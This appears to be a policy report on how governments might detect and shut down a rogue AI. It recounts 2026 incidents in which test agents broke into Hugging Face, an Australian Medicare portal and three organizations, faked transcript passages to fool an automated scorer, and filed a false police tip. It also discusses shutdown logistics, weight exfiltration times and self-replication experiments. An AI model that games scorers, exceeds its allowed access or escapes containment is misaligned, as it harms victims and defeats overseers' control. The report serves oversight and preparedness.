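OpenAI read about the incident and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, when agents attacked its computers in a separate episode. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day. By July 23 it believed it had shut down every model in the family responsible, but it then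 found another version still running and switched it off on July 29.

OpenAI took 12 days after the July 8 escape to attribute the attack, and nine more to finish the shutdown. The shutdown took that long even though OpenAI wanted the models off, controlled the computers and needed nobody's permission. The earlier failures are more worrying. The monitoring worked in June and people reviewed what it found, but they underestimated the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

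These agents also made little effort to hide from people. They did try to fake their own transcripts because they thought an automated scorer would read them, and METR found small faked passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI saw little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. An AI that wanted to deceive its developer would presumably take longer to catch.

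Working out what the agents were trying to do was hard too. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much of it. A government facing an unidentified AI on somebody else's computers would have no such transcripts.

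### Governments that heard from the company

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

- On June 19, between about 4 and 5 a.m., the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
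- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, having found it in a review of billions of old agent runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- On September 11, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff saw the email during a daily check.
- On September 15, they confirmed that the flaw was real.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach.

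OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's protocols had been inadequate. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

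In the third case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it came across a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic also briefed the White House.

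Anthropic had found more serious intrusions in July. Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its test runs. Within a day, it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two victims it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

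| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | Who was told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 8–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | Law enforcement by July 16; Hugging Face learned the source on July 20 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI | By August 12 | Services Australia on September 10; prime minister's office nine days later |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | Anthropic | September 28 | Police on October 7; White House by October 9 |
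| Three Claude intrusions | From April | Anthropic | July 24 | Notices to the victims on July 27 |

No government was the first to notice the problem in any of these cases. A dangerous AI might be reported faster, because the stakes here were low and OpenAI would surely have alerted the government sooner if people had been in danger. But urgency helps only once somebody knows there is a problem. The Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and up to 54 of those days passed before the developer knew about it. In the Philadelphia case, the developer did not know for 72 of the 81 days.

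Detection has since improved. Anthropic has built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a human in real time, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI found that a review system it already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it checked. Such tools could cut detection time from months to minutes for behavior their designers expect, but a monitor built to catch escapes might still miss a model submitting a police tip form.

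### What officials did in RAND's exercises

None of these incidents forced a government to decide whether to shut an AI down, so the evidence on that step comes mostly from games. In spring 2025 the research organization RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the two-hour game four times, each time with a different group of 10 to 16 people playing senior US national security officials who had to advise the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

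In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories.

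In every run, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so a wrong guess during that first week could have set it against the country whose help it would soon need.

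The players did find measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Similarly, in July Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability and replaced its credentials without knowing whose agents had used it. Slow attribution is therefore a bigger problem for a government that wants to strike the source than for one protecting its own systems.

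Smith and colleagues also reported that in all four runs the players wanted to switch off infected machines selectively, but they did not know which infrastructure to unplug first and thought the government was poorly equipped for the task. In the second turn they wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

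A two-hour game with no preparation is weak evidence about how a real government would perform, because it captures people's first thoughts without the staff work that would normally follow. The designers scripted the one-week delay, so that delay does not measure how long attribution takes. They also had the AI spread around the world before anyone could act, which explains some of the pessimism. Of the 50 players in RAND's count, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials played in the same run. The exercise also did not test whether the capabilities that players asked for would have helped, which RAND plans to explore in later runs.

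The most credible finding is that there was no plan. The players included serving officials and former deputy secretaries, who had a fair chance of knowing about any plan, although they could not have discussed a secret one. The week allowed in the script was also close to the time taken in a real case. OpenAI traced the activity at Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after their first command there, with an honest developer and a cooperative victim sharing information.

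### Days, weeks or months

The incidents suggest two rough response times. The first is three months, based on the Medicare incident, in which the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, not counting any time to make a decision there. The second is three weeks, the time OpenAI took in July from the agents' escape to the last shutdown. A third, five days, is a guess at how quickly a government might respond with live monitoring, a rehearsed plan and a company that alerts it immediately. The table shows how much of a takeoff would be over by the time each response was complete, if the trouble began on the first day.

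| Length of takeoff | Five-day response | Three-week response | Three-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days (fast in Bostrom's sense) | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| One month | 16% | 69% | Too late |
| Four months | 4% | 17% | 76% |
| One year | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| Three years | Under 1% | 2% | 8% |

A response that takes days would be in time for any takeoff longer than a few weeks. A response that takes weeks would be in time only if the takeoff lasted several months, and one that takes months is reasonably safe only if the takeoff lasts a year or more. In Forethought's simulation, the chance of at least three years' progress within four months was 41 percent.

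The percentages make a slow response look better than it is, because much of the progress in an accelerating takeoff comes near the end. A week's delay would therefore matter far more in the last month than in the first, when it would matter little. In the fastest case worked out earlier, software doubles in quality ten times in 3.3 months. A response that took 92 days would be complete about nine days before the tenth doubling. By then the software would be about 75 times as good as at the start, and it would double nearly four more times in those nine days.

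People may also lose control late in the takeoff. If that happens in the tenth month of a year-long takeoff, only two months remain. A rogue AI could also copy itself elsewhere before it finishes improving. The agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to spread through its systems, so even a five-day response could be quick enough to stop an AI from becoming much more capable but too slow to prevent its escape.

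### A takeoff that outsiders cannot see

A company going through a software intelligence explosion puts up no new buildings that satellites could photograph, and if it keeps its best model internal, its customers won't notice either. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, so hardly anyone outside the company could have known what it was capable of until it broke into a computer system.

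Inspectors would see more, but they need time. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data took 11 weeks. With the median speed-up in Forethought's simulation, software would double about seven times in that period, which would take 21 months at the old pace. An audit of that kind would therefore be badly out of date by the time it was published.

The most useful warning signs are therefore ones that a company can measure continuously. They include the share of research that agents complete without help, the rate at which scores on internal tests rise, any sudden shift of chips from serving customers to the company's own research, and unexpected traffic leaving a test environment. The company holds all of this information, so a government has to ask for it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23,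 because the company's first reply had not addressed the question.

The signs available outside the company are cruder. A state could track large concentrations of compute, collect incident reports from victims and give employees a safe way to raise the alarm. But victims can report only what they notice, and most of the victims in 2026 noticed nothing.

### Whether there would be a warning shot

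Many people hope for a warning shot, an incident bad enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot.

There are good reasons to expect such incidents. Today's AI systems are far from able to defeat anyone, but they already misbehave often and tend to do so carelessly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of further incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies. The agents in OpenAI's tests wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. A takeoff could come without any warning only if AI went from this carelessness to near-perfect concealment without a visible failure in between.

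Warnings have also led AI companies to act. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own three intrusions, and Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests the day it saw the first signs of the intrusions. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office.

Others doubt that there will be many more warning shots. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major one that "might be the last one we get". A more capable system might understand that a small, visible violation would give it away. Developers also train models not to misbehave in ways they have already seen, which could make the models safer or only make the remaining problems harder to spot. Anthropic tested two newer models in a copy of one of its July incidents. Both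 took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier model, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. This is encouraging if it means they would stop in a real environment, but Anthropic is cautious about concluding that, because the test was in fact a simulation.

People can also see a warning and explain it away. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the result of a rare combination of events. Anthropic considers its own July incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, so it mainly blames the test setup rather than the models' aims. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is blunter, with a heading that reads "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". These readings of the individual cases are defensible, but they make it easy to respond to each incident by repairing a sandbox. The researchers who spoke to Axios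 doubted that better security controls alone would prevent the next one.

The incidents of 2026 refute the pessimists' strongest claim, that there would be no warning at all, but they are not a good reason to count on another warning. In a fast takeoff, the stage at which AI is dangerous enough to frighten a government but still careless enough to get caught might last only weeks. Australia took longer than that to find out about its own portal.

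### Plans for an emergency

A RAND study published in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, described much of what would go wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies had no common way of analyzing a loss-of-control incident and disagreed about which signs should worry them. Detection depended on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and there was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The study also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

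Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and written escalation procedures that companies would practice regularly. They also said governments should consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track compute. Most of this is emergency planning of the kind airports and chemical plants already do, and none of it requires knowing how fast a takeoff would be.

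*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has a three-level scale that could supply the missing threshold. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic damage US agencies use to define a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. On this scale, the Philadelphia tip is clearly a deviation, and the other incidents of 2026 probably are too.

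By December 2026 governments had begun to prepare, mostly by arranging to hear about incidents sooner. On October 9 the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around February 1, 2027. Australia has a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed AI crises by playing cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). As publicly described, these measures don't establish who would order a shutdown or on what evidence.

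How soon a government acts depends heavily on what evidence triggers its plan. A plan that starts only when damage passes some threshold will miss a takeoff inside a company, which may harm nobody until near the end. A plan could instead start when a developer finds agents evading its controls, even if they have not hurt anyone. That would produce more false alarms, and companies would complain about the interruptions. But under such a rule, OpenAI would have delayed a benchmark by stopping its test on June 27, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

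## Shutting down an AI whose computers can be found

A government that notices a rogue AI in time and decides to stop it still has to reach the computers. The easiest case is an AI that runs at a known address on the government's own territory, in a building with a lawful owner. If the state can't shut down an AI there, it has little hope of stopping one that runs on hidden machines or abroad.

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University examined this case for the United States. They concluded that if officials decided tomorrow to stop a rogue AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state authorities could do it quickly within the law. A frightened government may act without waiting for a judge, but it would still face some physical obstacles.

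### The six steps

For each step on their ladder of responses, Colgan and colleagues specify who would act and why the step might fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and keys | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
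| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force others to cut the site's network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the site's landlord | One missed connection could be enough for the AI, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
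| 6. Cut the site off from the electrical grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

A developer can take the first three steps from a keyboard. OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face attack this way, but it took nine days to find and switch off the last version of the model. Agents have already shown some ability to get past the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and cases in which agents acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

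Shutting down the building is simple if the operator cooperates. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who considers a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", since somebody can just unplug a cable. He thinks local measures could be enough for the kind of incident seen so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

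A government may need to act in a different order from the ladder's. Suppose the AI has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes in total. A complete copy could leave the building in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and large data centers have much faster connections. Cutting only the grid power would leave the site running on its generators, so the AI could go on sending out copies. Cutting every network connection would contain the AI even if the power stayed on, though it would not eradicate it. Officials who can do only one of the two in the first half hour should therefore cut the network.

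Cutting a large site off from the network is hard because it may have fiber lines from several carriers. Each carrier is a private company that would want to know who was giving the order and on what authority. The site's electrical connection is much easier to find.

### A rogue AI in a rented data center

Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a dangerous AI runs at a known address and nobody switches it off. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation data center, which rents out space and power for computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new accounts for itself under the firm's billing relationship, so no complete list of its access exists. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees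 and adapts faster than the people defending against it.

Nobody in this scenario has both the knowledge and the means to stop the agent. The developer of the original model has no operational control over the modified agent or its hardware. The firm has that control, but the agent is feeding it false logs. The data center's operator could cut the power within minutes but sees only a paying customer. The victims know someone is attacking them, but not from where.

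Colgan and colleagues designed the scenario to make the early steps fail, so it can't show how likely such a failure is. But parts of it have happened. In July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until it compared information with OpenAI. The scenario also suggests that the hard part would be connecting the attack to the address and convincing the operator. The operator could end the incident that afternoon if it believed the police, but otherwise it might reasonably ask for a court order before switching off a paying customer.

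Colgan and colleagues list five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the AI, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

### Backup power

A data center that loses its grid connection normally keeps running. Batteries take over at once and last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Many sites store enough fuel to run the generators for a day or more.

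Two events in Virginia show how well this works. Just before 8 a.m. on July 22, 2026, equipment failed on a high-voltage line serving Ashburn, in the world's densest concentration of data centers. The data centers' control systems detected the disturbance and switched to backup power, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. The switch removed more than 3 gigawatts of demand from the grid that PJM operates in 13 states and Washington, D.C., about 3 percent of its load. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) later put the drop at roughly 3.8 gigawatts, the largest of its kind in PJM's history.

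In the earlier event, about 60 data centers with a combined demand of 1.5 gigawatts left the grid and stayed off it for hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). The certification company AI CERTs dates the event to July 10, 2024.

Neither event was an attempt to shut anything down, and Dominion Energy, the local utility, stressed that it had not disconnected anyone in July 2026. But if a utility opened a circuit breaker to stop a rogue AI, it would probably trigger the same automatic response, and the AI might lose only a moment of computing.

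During the sudden disconnection in July, lights flickered for about ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and Miami, but operators kept the grid stable and there was no widespread blackout. Disconnecting a single site that draws one gigawatt would be a much smaller shock, so fear of a blackout is a poor reason to leave one dangerous site connected, though it is a better reason not to cut off every large data center in a region at once.

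Some AI companies now generate much of their own electricity because the grid cannot supply it fast enough. Elon Musk's company xAI set up as many as 35 natural-gas turbines to get its Colossus data center running quickly, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on on-site gas turbines. Cutting off grid power would not shut down a site that makes all its own electricity, but the turbines need a steady supply of gas, which a government could stop instead.

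Backup power is therefore an obstacle to switching off a data center from a distance, but it does much less to protect the site from people inside it. Somebody has to stop the generators as well as the grid supply, and an employee who knows the building can do this fastest. Wasinger and Yang's plan would require operators to do it.

### What the law allows

If private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, according to Colgan and colleagues. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or account for the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

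Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives Washington one fast emergency power over electricity. It lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation and delivery of power during an emergency. In a May 2026 order for the PJM region, the Department of Energy (2026) found an emergency because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities and "other causes". A lawyer might try to argue that a rogue AI falls under "other causes". But Congress wrote the section to get electricity to people who need it, and using it to cut off a customer because of what its computers are doing would be new.

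Worse, the recent orders would help keep an AI running. They let PJM tell data centers to use their own backup generators when the grid is short of power. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (E&E News) calls this curtailing the data centers, but the machines inside stay on. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that the government announced a similar measure in October.

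The orders are more encouraging about speed. PJM applied for an order on September 1, and the Department of Energy issued it the same day, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Federal officials can evidently act within hours when the law clearly covers the emergency and everyone involved has seen the paperwork before, but neither would be true with a rogue AI.

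Texas has a more direct power under a state law that lets the grid operator cut off data centers in an emergency, which O'Donovan describes in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*. Legislators passed it after seeing forecasts of soaring demand and with the 2021 winter storm in mind, when more than 200 people died. The law is about power shortages and has no provision for dangerous software. Still, officials who have worked out how to disconnect a data center in a storm will have done some of the practical work for other emergencies, although they would also have to deal with the generators.

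The closest federal power for cutting network connections is probably Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president take over or close wire communications during a war or a threat of war. No president has used it to cut off part of the internet, and it is unclear whether a runaway system built by an American company would meet that condition.

Colgan and colleagues' argument is about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a civilizational emergency, they think officials might quickly disregard the legal and organizational obstacles. There is a precedent for acting before the courts can rule. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, but by then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks. A president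 who illegally seized a data center might also lose in court, but long after the machines had been shut down.

Legal doubt could still delay a shutdown, because a president can't personally disconnect anything. The order has to pass through a utility's control room or a carrier's legal department, where people may refuse to act until someone promises that they won't be liable. A larger problem is that officials will follow ordinary procedure until they are convinced that the emergency is grave. The law therefore matters most early on, while an AI seems only moderately dangerous, and that may be when a shutdown would still work.

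### How many buildings there are

An army that wanted to stop anyone from training a leading model would have to shut down fairly few sites. Musk has written that Colossus and two nearby xAI data centers will together need almost 2 gigawatts. According to AI CERTs, all US data centers used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, which works out to an average of roughly 20 gigawatts. That could have supplied at most 20 sites of one gigawatt each. At 12 percent, the top of the range projected for 2028, the maximum would be about 60. The true number must be much smaller, because most data centers do work other than training AI.

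Power consumption suggests that dozens of places at most can produce a frontier model, and that they are hard to hide. It is only a rough guide, since a company can spread a training run over several smaller sites.

Running one copy of a model might take only a single server, drawing about 10 kilowatts, or a full rack of chips drawing about 125, depending on the model's size. The 60 data centers that disconnected from the Virginia grid in 2024 drew an average of 25 megawatts each, enough for about 200 of those racks. Loudoun County, where Ashburn is, has more than 200 data centers. Most of them may not contain suitable chips, but a copy of the AI would need only a small part of one building. Soldiers could guard every gigawatt site in the country but couldn't inspect every rack that might be running a copy.

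Force should be easy to use at a known site. The guards and fences that keep thieves out of data centers wouldn't delay an infantry company for long. On its own territory, a government can send technicians with the soldiers to disconnect the network, stop the generators and switch off the machines. It doesn't need to bomb the building, which could destroy logs that may show whether the AI has sent anything elsewhere. The technicians can copy those logs after the shutdown.

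Bombing would make sense mainly if nobody could get inside quickly enough, or if the government wanted the site out of action for a long time. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that AI data centers need electrical equipment whose supply chains are vulnerable to disruption. A site that lost its power equipment might therefore wait a long time for replacements, even if most of its chips survived.

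### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's war with the United States and Israel provides some evidence of what weapons do to data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud computing facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, considers these strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the giant firms that rent out computing.

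AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a data center and caused sparks and fire. By Monday evening it was blaming drones. In a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS said the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that some sites had needed fire suppression.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 AWS services went down in the region. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that ordinary users had trouble with banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did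 not disclose whether the strikes had affected it.

The outage lasted much longer than AWS first hoped. After the fire forced the authorities to cut power to a cluster of the UAE data centers, AWS expected to need at least a day to restore it, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. A day later it warned of a "prolonged" recovery. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* reports that in late March the conflict was still disrupting AWS's Bahrain region, and AWS was helping customers there move to servers in other parts of the world.

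This gives the backstop argument some support. An attacker used a few drones to disable large data centers for a considerable time, without access to the buildings or help from the owner. Officials at the scene also cut the power to a major data center at short notice, but they did so because the building was on fire, a reason nobody was likely to dispute.

The same events show why destroying a building may not stop what was running in it. Cloud companies design their systems to survive the loss of a site. The third zone in the UAE stayed online, and customers whose servers had failed could move their work to another continent. An AI with copies in several regions would have had the same protection, though one whose only copy was in a damaged building could well have been lost.

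*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. This dependence will make officials more reluctant to switch off a data center, even when they know where it is and have the authority to do so.

### When a shutdown works

A shutdown has a good chance of success if the AI runs at only a few sites, officials know about all of them, and no working copy exists anywhere else. The operators' cooperation also helps a great deal. Soldiers can take over a site without the operators' consent, but they can't easily replace the operators' knowledge of how it is wired.

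Colgan and colleagues consider only an AI that can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They add that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an AI can move before people can detect the move and order a shutdown, the shutdown is unlikely to work.

The condition about copies is the hardest to check. If the logs show no unusual traffic, a company may be confident that its model was never copied elsewhere, but a rogue AI could have falsified those logs. Officials may therefore have to switch off a site without knowing whether this will end the emergency or only slow it down. They should usually do it anyway if the site is a developer's main data center, because an escaped copy would improve far more slowly without its chips.

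The AI most likely to go through a fast takeoff is also the easiest to find, because its developer would know where its computers are. But it would probably not give anyone a reason to shut it down.

### Building the switch in advance

Since the obstacles are mostly practical, several people have proposed removing them beforehand. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data center chip could be made to stop working unless it received a keep-alive signal from the authorities each minute. Officials could then shut down an AI by withholding the signal, without having to reach it. Generators couldn't keep the AI running, and neither could an uncooperative operator.

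The design involves a trade-off between safety and reliability. One message a minute comes to 525,600 a year. Even if each had a 99.999 percent chance of arriving, a chip would miss about five a year and stop even though nothing was wrong. Chip makers could allow a grace period of ten minutes, but in that time a rogue AI with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send out more than a third of the two-terabyte file from the earlier example.

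Hackers and hostile governments would also have a strong motive to steal control of the signal, because whoever controlled it could switch off much of the economy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory kill switch would bring about the disaster it is supposed to prevent. That claim is too strong to apply to every kind of switch. One signal for every chip in the country creates a lot of new danger, but an operator's ability to turn off its own building adds little. The signal would also have no effect on the millions of chips that companies have already installed without it.

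*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests mechanical circuit breakers that would trip automatically and cut the power to the internet, and thereby to AI. Hackers could not reach the breakers because they would have no internet connection. A purely mechanical breaker is a sensible way to keep software from interfering with a shutdown. Making it automatic is much less sensible, because a breaker cannot tell a rogue AI from ordinary heavy internet use. A false alarm would cut off hospitals, banks and the emergency services, which all rely on the internet.

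A cheaper measure would be to limit how much data can leave the building. If a company capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the AI's weights at a hundredth of the speed assumed earlier, copying them out would take nearly two days instead of 27 minutes, which might be long enough for a court to issue an order. The cap would have to be in hardware that the AI could not reconfigure. It would inconvenience engineers who need to move large files, and it would do nothing about a copy that had already left.

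Lieu and Moran's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was still in committee in mid-September, when Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. Colgan and colleagues consider current proposals insufficient because the proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School similarly told Hall that companies have "no prayer" of a working kill switch without policies they have settled in advance.

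Rehearsals would be the most direct way to fill this gap. At one data center, the operator, the utility, the network carriers and the local police could practice a complete disconnection, including the generators. They would learn how many network lines the building actually has, who has the keys to the generator room at night, and how long the disconnection takes. The drill could be limited to one hall so that customers would hardly notice it. It couldn't show how a hostile AI would respond, but it would expose failures that would occur even if the AI didn't resist.

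Companies have little reason to volunteer. Vermeer told Hall that they lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A company that stops its machines for a six-hour drill falls six hours behind its rivals, but a law requiring the same drill of every large data center would set them all back equally.

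## Fighting an AI that has spread across the world's computers

Shutting down a data center stops an AI only if the AI has nowhere else to run. If copies are running in dozens of countries, a government needs either a weapon that reaches all of them or a way to hold them back while people track them down.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would attack the rogue AI. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a local cutoff switch trivial, was much less confident about these. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he had noticed that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

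Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without people to maintain its machines, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. He also assumes that officials already know this and that the United States has to act alone at short notice. He leaves aside local measures such as cutting power to known data centers. After a brief look, he also rejects high-powered microwave weapons and strikes on power plants and computing sites because they would be hard to scale worldwide.

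### Where a copy could run

Experts disagree about whether an AI could spread this far. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. He was describing a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller. Criminals have long run botnets on badly secured cameras and TV boxes, and Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*.

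Skeptics doubt that a rogue AI could get enough chips. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told CBS News, in *Could AI really take over the internet?*, that a major takeover would need enormous computing power. Advanced chips are scarce, and he thought an AI would need human help to get many more of them. Vishal Misra of Columbia University added that the internet's routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems, so there is "no central switch to flip". This would make the internet harder for an AI to seize, but also harder for a government to shut down.

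Copying a large model is also likely to be noticed. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told several models to break into other computers on a test network and copy themselves there. Some succeeded, copying both the weights and the software that lets a model act as an agent. But the test computers had deliberate security holes, and Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, objected that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be easy to notice.

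Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap between tests and real conditions. Success rates in its self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But at the end of 2025, the institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

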